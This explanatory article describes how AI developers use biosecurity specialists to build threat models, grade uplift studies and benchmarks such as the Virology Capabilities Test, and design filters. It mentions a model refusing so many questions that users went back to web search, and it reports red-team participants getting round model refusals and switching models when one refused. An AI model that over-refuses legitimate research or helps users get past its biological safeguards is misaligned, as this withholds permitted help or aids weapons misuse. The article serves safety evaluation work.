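# How AI developers consult biosecurity experts when they design model safeguards

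## What developers ask of biosecurity specialists

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer questions about almost any branch of biology. Their developers worry that some answers could help someone make a biological weapon. Since 2023, they have asked specialists outside computing to help them judge which answers carry that risk and decide what to do about them. These specialists come from virology, public health, the study of terrorism, and biosecurity, which is the work of keeping dangerous organisms, and the means of making them, away from people who would use them for harm. Some are employees, while others advise for a few weeks or grade a single test.

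A developer can test a model on ten thousand biology questions overnight and count the correct answers, but the count does not show which answers would help an attacker. A model that recites a chapter of a virology textbook gives an attacker nothing new, because the textbook is available in university libraries. But a dull-looking remark about why an experiment keeps failing could save someone months of work. An engineer who reads both transcripts will quite possibly worry more about the textbook chapter.

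In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI reported the same gap among its red teamers, who try to get harmful output from a model or defeat its safeguards. Most skilled red teamers may be unable to tell whether a biological answer is harmful, and most biologists have no red-teaming experience. OpenAI worked with both groups and paired them up for the most sophisticated tests.

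### The terms of the problem

Everybody would like to know the uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Suppose that twenty people who have never baked bread each try a loaf, ten with a search engine and ten with a search engine and a chatbot. If four loaves rise in the first group and seven in the second, the uplift is three loaves in ten, regardless of how the chatbot itself scores on a baking quiz. With groups that small, luck alone could produce the difference, a problem that real studies share.

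Most of the concern is about uplift to novices, people with at most basic scientific training and little or no laboratory experience. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company worried less about unheard-of threats than about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

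Experts differ from novices partly in their tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) gives two laboratory examples: the slight visual cues a scientist uses to time a reaction, and the steps of a protocol that nobody writes down. If most laboratory skill is tacit, a language model gives a novice little help, and much of the alarm is misplaced. Anthropic found no uplift in a 2024 trial of basic laboratory procedures, but participants who had only the internet also did surprisingly well. The company thought this suggested that tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than many have claimed. However, the trial had only eight participants, and Anthropic acknowledged that the procedures were fairly basic. Tacit knowledge probably matters least in procedures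 of that kind.

A developer cannot solve the problem by blocking all biology, because so much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate research and harm. Advice on keeping a culture free of contamination helps a yoghurt maker, a vaccine laboratory and, in principle, someone who wants to cause harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in a September 2026 Financial Times report that the same information goes into weapons and vaccines. The Irish Times also ran the report, under the title *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*.

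The developer needs a threat model, which is a stated account of who might attack, how, and where an AI model could help them. It also needs a capability threshold, a level of ability, written down in advance, at which it commits to stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse, filtering its output or limiting who has access.

### Four kinds of knowledge

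The term "biosecurity expert" covers people who know quite different things. A bench virologist knows which steps of a procedure go wrong, how long a beginner takes to notice, and how a colleague would suggest fixing the problem. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a model's troubleshooting advice is good or merely fluent. But few bench virologists have met anyone who wanted a biological weapon, and they may never have thought about how a laboratory result becomes one.

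Analysts who once worked in a weapons programme, or in the biodefense offices that study such programmes, know what governments attempted and where they got stuck. Much of this knowledge is secret, so an analyst may recognise a worrying answer but be unable to explain to an engineer what is wrong with it. Governments also hold current intelligence. Anthropic says they know things about attackers' plans and intentions that a company does not, and gives this as a reason for working with the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

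Terrorism researchers study which groups have wanted mass casualties, whom they recruit, and how soon they drop a difficult method when an easier one is available. A route that looks feasible to a virologist may require more patience than any known group would have. Terrorism researchers may also find evidence that no test of a model would produce. In July 2026, according to The Irish Times, University of Cambridge researchers described how Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for combat operations and weapons engineering as well as for propaganda.

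Public-health practitioners know how soon anyone would notice an outbreak after a release and how well hospitals would cope, and the severity of a scenario depends on both. They also know which questions are routine in their field. Epidemiologists ask how readily a virus spreads as part of their work, but a filter drafted only by security specialists might well block that question.

These kinds of expertise overlap only partly. In the expert panel for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of members reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. Developers still look for people who combine different kinds of expertise. In its job notice *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI seeks at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological,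 radiological and nuclear risks, and it counts intelligence analysis and casework on malicious actors as relevant background alongside microbiology and public-health security.

### The jobs

Developers first ask specialists to help build the threat model, because every later decision depends on it. OpenAI says it worked early on with specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism, and with academic researchers, to shape its own. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes two concerns that call for different advisers. A model may lower the barriers to entry, so that more people can do what experts already do, or it may raise the ceiling of harm, so that experts can do something worse. Someone who has taught beginners in a laboratory can say a good deal about the first. For the second, a developer needs researchers at the forefront of the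 field and people who know what a well-funded state might want.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It brings together company staff and outside specialists and publishes briefs on what they agree on. These briefs are a good guide to where the industry agrees, but they are not an outside check on the industry.

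According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), its members' thresholds are mostly slight variations on a single question: could the model significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them? Nearly every term in that question needs a specialist to interpret it. The Forum concedes that "significantly" has no agreed meaning, so each developer must use its own judgement. The baseline for the comparison is also hard to choose. If developers compare a new model with whatever tools exist today, each model may look like a small step beyond the last one while the total help available keeps growing. Comparing it with the internet of a fixed earlier year would show that growth, but the baseline would gradually stop reflecting what an attacker could actually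 use.

Developers also ask specialists to write and grade tests of their models. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of evaluations, from December 2024, distinguishes benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically), red-team exercises, and uplift studies, which are controlled comparisons of people who have a model with people who do not. Specialists write questions for the benchmarks and often answer them too, to provide a human score for comparison. The Forum says elsewhere that uplift studies do not require biosafety experts, but it presumably means as participants, since somebody still has to grade the results. In Anthropic's trials of written plans, biodefense experts did the grading with a detailed rubric. Writing such a rubric takes a good deal of judgement, for instance about which omissions would make a plan fail and which would only delay it.

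In red teaming, the specialist decides what counts as a success, because a model's answer reveals little if it is wrong or appears on the first page of a web search. OpenAI's red-teaming specialist sets scenarios and success criteria, reviews the reports, and makes the final decision on biological risk before the company pays a bounty to an outside researcher who found a weakness.

Developers also ask specialists to help define what a filter should block. The usual filter is a classifier, a separate model that learns from labelled examples and blocks inputs and outputs it classifies as harmful. The post described in OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* involves drawing up structured lists of chemical and biological risks to inform training data, benchmarks and monitoring. Anthropic (2026), in a notice for a biological safety scientist, describes work with internal and external threat-modelling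 experts on training data for its safety systems. It wants those systems to resist attack while seldom stopping legitimate researchers. These aims conflict, and specialists can explain the consequences of missing harmful content and of blocking legitimate research.

When a filter flags a conversation, a person may have to read it. OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* indicates that the company employs investigators with relevant expertise to examine suspected biological and chemical misuse. In *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, OpenAI seeks people who think in terms of "actor, environment, and trajectory — not just prompt content". For example, a question that may deserve an answer when it comes from a doctoral student in a virology department may deserve a closer look when it follows a month of odd questions.

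The same notice covers vetting users for trusted access, which gives them capabilities withheld from the public. Here the specialist assesses institutions more than text, checking whether a laboratory is what it claims to be and who oversees its work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested borrowing from drug companies, whose staff routinely handle dangerous material under company protocols. That would save developers some work but do little for a small university group without such protocols.

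Job notices are evidence of what companies want specialists to do, but not of how often companies follow a specialist's advice when it would delay a product. People disagree about how independent specialists are in such cases.

### Where advice enters the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by what they do and where they act (inside the model, in the system around it, or in society).

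Some safeguards limit what the model can do. Developers can remove texts from the training data or try to erase knowledge after training. Specialists have to identify which texts to remove, and the choice is rarely clear-cut because knowledge of pathogens also supports vaccine work. The Forum adds that worrying abilities can arise from combinations of harmless-looking data, so a specialist who reviews documents one at a time could approve them all and miss the risk they pose together.

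Behavioural safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in the model but train it not to disclose that knowledge. Developers therefore need specialists' advice on when an explanation becomes detailed enough to serve as instructions. OpenAI's stated default for the general public is to offer high-level explanations that an expert can use and withhold the details a novice would need.

Developers also ask about detection, which includes classifiers on single exchanges and monitoring of accounts over time. Frontier Model Forum points out that an outright refusal may prompt a malicious user to change approach and become harder to detect, so in some cases a developer might do better to watch than to refuse. That question has more to do with intelligence work than with biology, so someone who has run investigations is better placed to advise on it than a virologist.

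Access controls determine who can use which models and capabilities, through staged releases, country restrictions and identity checks. In July 2025 the Forum classed identity checks for particular capabilities as experimental, but by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had trusted-access programmes, so this part of the specialist's work has grown quickly.

The remaining safeguards are outside the AI companies. For example, firms that make DNA to order can screen sequences and customers, and AI developers can help them with information and better screening tools. When the Forum wrote its taxonomy, no law required those firms to screen, and not all of them did.

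The Forum recommends several layers of safeguards, reasoning that each is imperfect but that they should fail independently. It does not say which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure each layer's robustness. The layers may not fail independently, however. If one list of dangerous topics, from one group of advisers, shapes the training data, the benchmarks and the monitoring, anything missing from the list is missing from every layer. Developers therefore have reason to consult more than one group, and to have the people who test a filter work from a different list than the people who designed it.

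AI agents, which plan and use other software with little supervision, make this advice harder to give. The Frontier Model Forum observes in its 2026 brief that warning signs may be spread across an agent's tool use, code and data access, with nothing alarming in any single exchange. Specialists who are used to grading answers would have to learn to assess whole workflows.

### Why biology gets this treatment

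Developers also worry about cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda. Anthropic says biology differs first in the possible scale of harm, since a virus can spread far beyond its first target. The company adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have weakened material obstacles that used to protect everyone by accident. It still considers the danger low in probability and high in impact.

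The historical record has too few cases to show how often human-caused epidemics occur, so the available estimates are expert judgements. Several of the people who spoke to the Financial Times about biological risk cited Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people and injured thousands on Tokyo trains in 1995, but the cult used sarin, a nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. The median expert in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the Financial Times that there is no scientific consensus yet on the level of risk that AI poses in biology.

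Developers can test a model's hacking ability in a purely digital environment, but no one can run the decisive experiment in biology. As Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND put it in The Irish Times, "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Even permissible laboratory work is slow and costly. Publishing a detailed account of what a model can do may also create an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure. Withholding results, however, means that fewer outsiders can check them.

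Developers therefore rely on proxy tasks, harmless tasks chosen because success at them should indicate ability at dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes one large example, a laboratory study backed by the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. Novices in the study attempt a multi-step procedure, some with a leading AI model and some with only the internet. The study can measure how much the model helps with that procedure, but the developer has to rely on a specialist's judgment of how closely the procedure resembles the dangerous one. OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" of this kind.

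## The first studies with specialist graders, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model. More than 50 people took part, from fields including law, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and biological risk. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they had early versions of the model with few safeguards. To study unconventional weapons, red teamers chose a set of questions and tried to answer them with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find public but obscure information and explain it to a non-expert. Many of GPT-4's answers were also too vague to use or wrong, and the long answers were wrong more often.

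The specialists who made this rough comparison knew what to ask and could spot a wrong answer, whereas a novice might well have wasted time following one. OpenAI also admitted that its choice of testers was biased. Most had higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, so they probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. In response to the testing as a whole, the company trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and built classifiers to help monitor use.

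Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a biology exercise in which the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists over six months. They first worked out what information would be dangerous and how accurate and reliable a model's answers would have to be, since an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information. The specialists then questioned a version of the model without the monitoring used in Anthropic's public product. It rarely answered at an expert level in most areas, but often did in a few. Anthropic judged the model's advantage over the internet to be small but growing, and warned that the risk could become real within two to three years. The company changed its training so that the model could better tell harmful from harmless biology, and added classifier filters to the public version.

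Anthropic had also approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to red-team its models. The *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), prepared for a United States Senate forum that December, describes the method. Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge gaps that hold attackers back, and asked each at least ten times because a language model gives different answers to the same question. The model answered almost all of them correctly at least once. Gryphon also put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions simulating models from several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a year earlier his team would probably have called the risk low, and that a year later a model that could truly help an attacker might already have been available.

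He also conceded that none of this showed whether a search engine or a library would have helped an attacker just as much. Anthropic's forecast held up fairly well. In 2025 the company said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying that it would.

### RAND's attack plans on paper

Answering Casagrande's question properly requires a comparison group. RAND, with Gryphon's help, ran the first well-known study that had one. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, played attackers in teams of three. The main comparison involved 12 teams. Four had only the internet, and eight had the internet and one of two language models, which the report does not name. Each team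 drew one of four scenarios and wrote an attack plan, without doing any laboratory work. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the exercise over seven weeks.

Eight specialists, four for biology and four for security, graded the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's biology and operations marks into a viability score using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan with 3 for both scores 3.0, while a plan with 5 for one and 1 for the other scores only 2.2. The score penalizes such imbalance because good logistics cannot make up for biology that would fail. The graders marked the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the harshest grader spoke first and the most generous second, and everyone submitted a final mark after the discussion. The meeting lowered scores by more than half a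 point on average.

The teams with a model averaged 3.30 points, slightly below the internet-only teams' 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance 64% of the time. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05. Teams using one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). None of the teams, with or without a model, produced a plan that was close to workable.

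The final figures show no statistically significant gain in operational planning for teams with a model. Teams with one of the models scored 0.88 points higher on operations (p = 0.14), and the gain across both models was 0.31 points (p = 0.41). The figures do not support Casagrande's statement to the Senate forum a month earlier that teams with a model planned the operational side "significantly better".

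Three extra teams make the results harder to interpret. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15, although they had a model to help them. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting round a model's refusals, produced the best plan, but after reading the chat logs, Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of published papers. Only four specialists graded that plan, and they did not discuss it at the meeting that lowered the other plans' marks. Differences between teams apparently mattered more than access to a model, and with only four teams in the control group, one weak team can shift the average a good deal.

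The models also had their safeguards on. One of them refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The study is therefore better evidence of what an attacker could get from those two products in the summer of 2023 than of what the models knew.

Those products are long out of date, and the finding has not lasted. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, which the company contrasted with the RAND result, people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than people with only the internet. RAND's own *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that models from 2024 do add to the danger, and that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create false confidence. Its evidence, which consists of conversations with three models and historical examples, gives a reason to doubt the earlier reassuring result but does not measure uplift.

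### OpenAI's trial with Gryphon Scientific

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared in the same month as the RAND report. Its trial was larger than RAND's and used individuals instead of teams. Of the 100 participants, 50 had laboratory experience and a doctorate in biology, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Gryphon's specialists wrote five research tasks, one for each stage they distinguished in creating a biological threat, and participants had five hours to do them all.

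A Gryphon virologist with more than ten years' experience of assessing dual-use science graded the answers against a detailed rubric. A second specialist confirmed the marks, and OpenAI checked them again with a model. Neither specialist knew which participants had used GPT-4. They marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the practical details) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how hard they found each task.

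With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness, while the students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. OpenAI checked each difference with a one-sided t-test, a test of whether one group's average is higher than the other's by more than chance would explain. None was significant after the company corrected for the number of tests. The completeness gains may be partly due to chatbots writing at length, while people who search the web do not always write down everything they find. GPT-4 users were no faster, whereas the red teamers of 2023 had saved hours. This may be because each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so there was little time to save.

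The figures don't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, because the two groups used different versions. The experts' version didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a novice could do with an unrestricted model.

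OpenAI fixed part of this problem in its next study. For GPT-4o, it again used questions and rubrics designed with Gryphon, but according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) it randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary model or the unrestricted one. Later models made the GPT-4 result outdated anyway. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its newest model had given novices some uplift in a small controlled study, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. By that June, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level in its own safety framework.

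### From a grade to a level of concern

An average gain of 0.88 points could come from people who improved from 2 to 3, whose answers would still be very poor. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, its threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without. OpenAI compared the counts with Barnard's exact test, which suits small groups, and again found no statistically significant differences.

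OpenAI set the cut-off at 8, although under the rubric only a 10 meant that the answer would have worked. It reasoned that an answer close to 10 also deserves concern, which is sensible, but there is no biological basis for deciding how close. When the company tried other cut-offs, 9 and 10 left too few people for a useful comparison on all but one task, while 7 gave much the same result as 8. So 8 was about the highest cut-off that left enough people to compare. That is a fair statistical reason to choose it, but it is unrelated to how dangerous an answer scoring 8 is.

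The rubric also affected the count, because participants who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps in that section, which they would never have reached. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that someone with a single early gap would then score much like someone who knew nothing. The person with the single gap is more worrying, because one good hint could close it. The tasks also concerned different biological agents, so that nobody could combine the answers to make a weapon. This was a wise precaution, but it means that even five perfect scores would not have amounted to a plan.

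OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would change as laboratory technology spread. A specialist can say what is missing from an answer that scores 8, but Gryphon's rubric gave no way to decide how many more such answers a company should tolerate before it acts.

### Reading a null result

Both studies found no significant difference, but small studies miss most effects that are not large, so this does not show that there was no difference, as many readers assumed. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their study could detect a change of about one point on the nine-point scale. Their published averages and test statistic are roughly consistent with any true effect between a loss of about 1.2 points and a gain of about 0.8. The study is therefore decent evidence against a gain of a full point, but no evidence against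 a gain of half a point. Mouton and colleagues accept that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Their headline finding, that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities, is harder to reconcile with that range and depends heavily on their reading of the chat logs.

OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" has a similar problem. "At most" implies an upper limit, but OpenAI said the trial could detect only very large effects.

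The sharper dispute was about OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons. If a researcher runs fifty tests at the usual 0.05 level and there are no real effects, two or three will come out significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. Five measures on five tasks in two groups would make fifty tests, so a difference would have to reach 0.001 to count as significant. Real effects must also meet that threshold, and in a trial with 25 people in each arm, few will. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the difference would have been significant. Walsh reports that this was the critics' main objection, though he describes it as if all the results would have been significant, not just total accuracy.

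The critics' case is good but incomplete. Total accuracy was the obvious measure, and it would have needed no correction if OpenAI had named it beforehand as the trial's single main measure. But corrections are meant to discourage picking one result from many afterwards. The footnote is better treated as a reason to repeat the trial with a single main measure than as proof that GPT-4 helped.

OpenAI pointed out that standard methods mainly guard against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may do far more harm. To address this, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter for safety, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and publish p-values both with and without correction. It also recommends that anyone claiming a model is safe run an equivalence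 test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit fixed beforehand. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues consider OpenAI's trial one of those that were too small.

These rules would have prevented much of the argument, but someone still has to choose the limit. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, for example, a fivefold improvement. That is impossible on RAND's scale because the internet-only teams already averaged 3.52 out of 9. A half-point difference also matters little between two plans that would both fail, but it could matter a great deal near the top of the scale.

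Larger trials cost more (OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh) and also teach more people about making biological threats. OpenAI limited its number of participants partly because of that risk. RAND estimated that it would have needed ten times its sample to detect a difference as small as the one it observed. That would mean about 120 teams, or 360 people, each spending up to 80 hours planning a biological attack.

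## The Virology Capabilities Test: experts write the questions and set the baseline

A written exam costs far less than a trial in which hundreds of people plan attacks. Specialists write the questions once, and developers can reuse them to test every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used example. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published it in April 2025 with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and they also took the exam to provide a human score for comparison.

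### How the virologists built the test

Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to the test's 322 questions. The questions cover practical work in a virology lab, especially what to do when an experiment fails, and many include an image. SecureBio left out anything overtly hazardous, as well as general molecular biology, which it tests separately. Leaving out hazardous material presumably made the questions safer to share, but it also means the test measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly.

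The virologists focused on troubleshooting because it relies heavily on tacit knowledge. Published papers mostly describe experiments that worked, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) says a textbook alone cannot teach someone how to fix one that failed.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. A baking version might show a photograph of a flat loaf, describe how the baker made it, and list seven possible explanations, three of them correct. Picking two of the three earns nothing, and neither does picking all three plus a wrong one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a later version of the test, writes the rule as

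Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the test-taker chose. The term after the summation sign equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, someone who guesses at random gets a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time. The rule also makes scores understate knowledge. If someone judges 81% of statements correctly and the errors are independent, that person scores about 23% on seven-statement questions (0.81⁷ ≈ 0.23). Someone who judges 89% correctly scores about 44%. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows that a model can double an expert's score without judging twice as many statements correctly.

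### What the expert baseline measures

About three dozen virologists took the test. Each answered only questions in their own speciality, since an expert on one family of viruses may know little about methods for another. Models are therefore compared with different specialists on each group of questions, which makes the baseline harder to beat.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

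Barring experts from consulting colleagues makes sense in a test of individuals, but it removes the help that a working virologist would probably seek first. Testing people on small subsets of the questions also makes each person's score less reliable. On another SecureBio test, the only expert to outscore a particular model had answered just two questions. An average over three dozen people is more reliable than any one person's score, but the sample is still small.

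The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released the same month as the test, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

Models had overtaken the virologists some months earlier, before anyone had published a human score. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks results on the test, lists 35% for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to outscore all the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations that June.

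Hindustan Times reports a higher range, 55% to 61%, for the latest models in May 2026. Those figures may come from the questions without images or from developers' own runs with different settings.

In July 2026, SecureBio revised the test and cut it to 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107. Reflection AI reports 52% for its own Beam model and 56.4% for GLM-5.2, the highest score among the 13 models it compared. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download a model that scores more than twice as high as the experts. Scores on these 107 questions are not directly comparable with results on the full test.

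### Novices with and without models

A model's own score does not measure uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, measured uplift with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding or design problems. Most did a single task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those without had to switch off the AI summaries in their search engine.

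In this study, novices averaged 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. On a companion test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher on general molecular biology, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models. The experts worked without models in all these comparisons, so the results do not show that a novice would beat a virologist who had the same tools.

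Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate overall, but this figure is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. By the researchers' own estimate, accuracy rose from roughly 5% to a little over 17%, about three and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain.

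The models did not help on every task. In a long virology design problem, participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to add because participants mainly had to interpret the relevant literature rather than find it.

More surprisingly, the best model working alone usually outscored the novices using models. In molecular biology, it scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' 25.3%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices averaged 27.7% although they had access to o3, which had scored 43.8% by itself. A participant who simply copied o3's answers would probably have done better than most of the group.

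About 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models. A virologist might know which of two confident explanations to believe, but a novice can do little more than ask another model. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields, where novices with models beat every model working alone. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, so the result is weak evidence that novices improve on what models can do alone.

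Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and they conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion goes too far, because some of these tests exclude hazardous material on purpose, and a well-designed filter should let most of those questions through. SecureBio later saw no refusals from GPT-5.5 on the Virology Capabilities Test, while Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions about human pathogens. The novices could switch to another model when one refused, which is a real problem but doesn't show that the filters failed.

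### From a high score to a weapon

Several separate claims must hold before beating virologists on this test would show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence for those claims is uneven.

The claim that the test measures practical knowledge is fairly well supported, because working virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and guessing earns almost nothing. The comparison with humans is somewhat less certain. According to Hindustan Times, scores of 55% to 61% are on a par with teams of top virologists. If so, a laboratory group that discusses its problems would score far higher than the 22.1% average for individual experts, and the models' lead over individuals exaggerates their lead over virologists who work together, as they do in practice.

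The knowledge tested must also be knowledge that an attacker lacks. Because the test excludes hazardous material, experts originally had to judge whether it was. The companion test on human pathogens comes closer to measuring such knowledge, because a panel of experts chose its pathogens for their potential for misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it, again above every expert SecureBio had tested. This part of the argument is therefore stronger than it was in April 2025. Neither test goes beyond laboratory work, though, and an attacker would face other problems after that.

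The novice then has to get the knowledge out of the model. An exam question makes this easier because its author has already noticed what matters, described it clearly and listed the possible explanations. A beginner in a lab may not realise that anything has gone wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. The gap between the novices' 27.7% and o3's 43.8% fits her point, even though those novices had a clearly written question to work from.

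People also have to apply the knowledge successfully in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices, suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained people.

Finally, somebody has to want to do this, obtain the materials and avoid detection, and the public version of the model has to answer their questions. A virology exam doesn't test any of these conditions. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological filters switched off to measure what the models could do.

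So a high score supports the limited conclusion that a shortage of written troubleshooting advice from experts no longer holds novices back as it once did. A low score would have supported a stronger conclusion, because a model that cannot solve a virologist's everyday problems is unlikely to coach a beginner through them. Developers could therefore once treat poor results as reassurance.

### What developers did with the scores

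SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* says such measurements are meant to inform developers' own policies, so that developers add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Developers took up the test, and TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 as saying that major laboratories share it through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025, and Hindustan Times reports that results of this kind influenced developers' recent decisions to add safeguards. It is hard to tell how much this one test influenced those decisions, because developers had several kinds of evidence.

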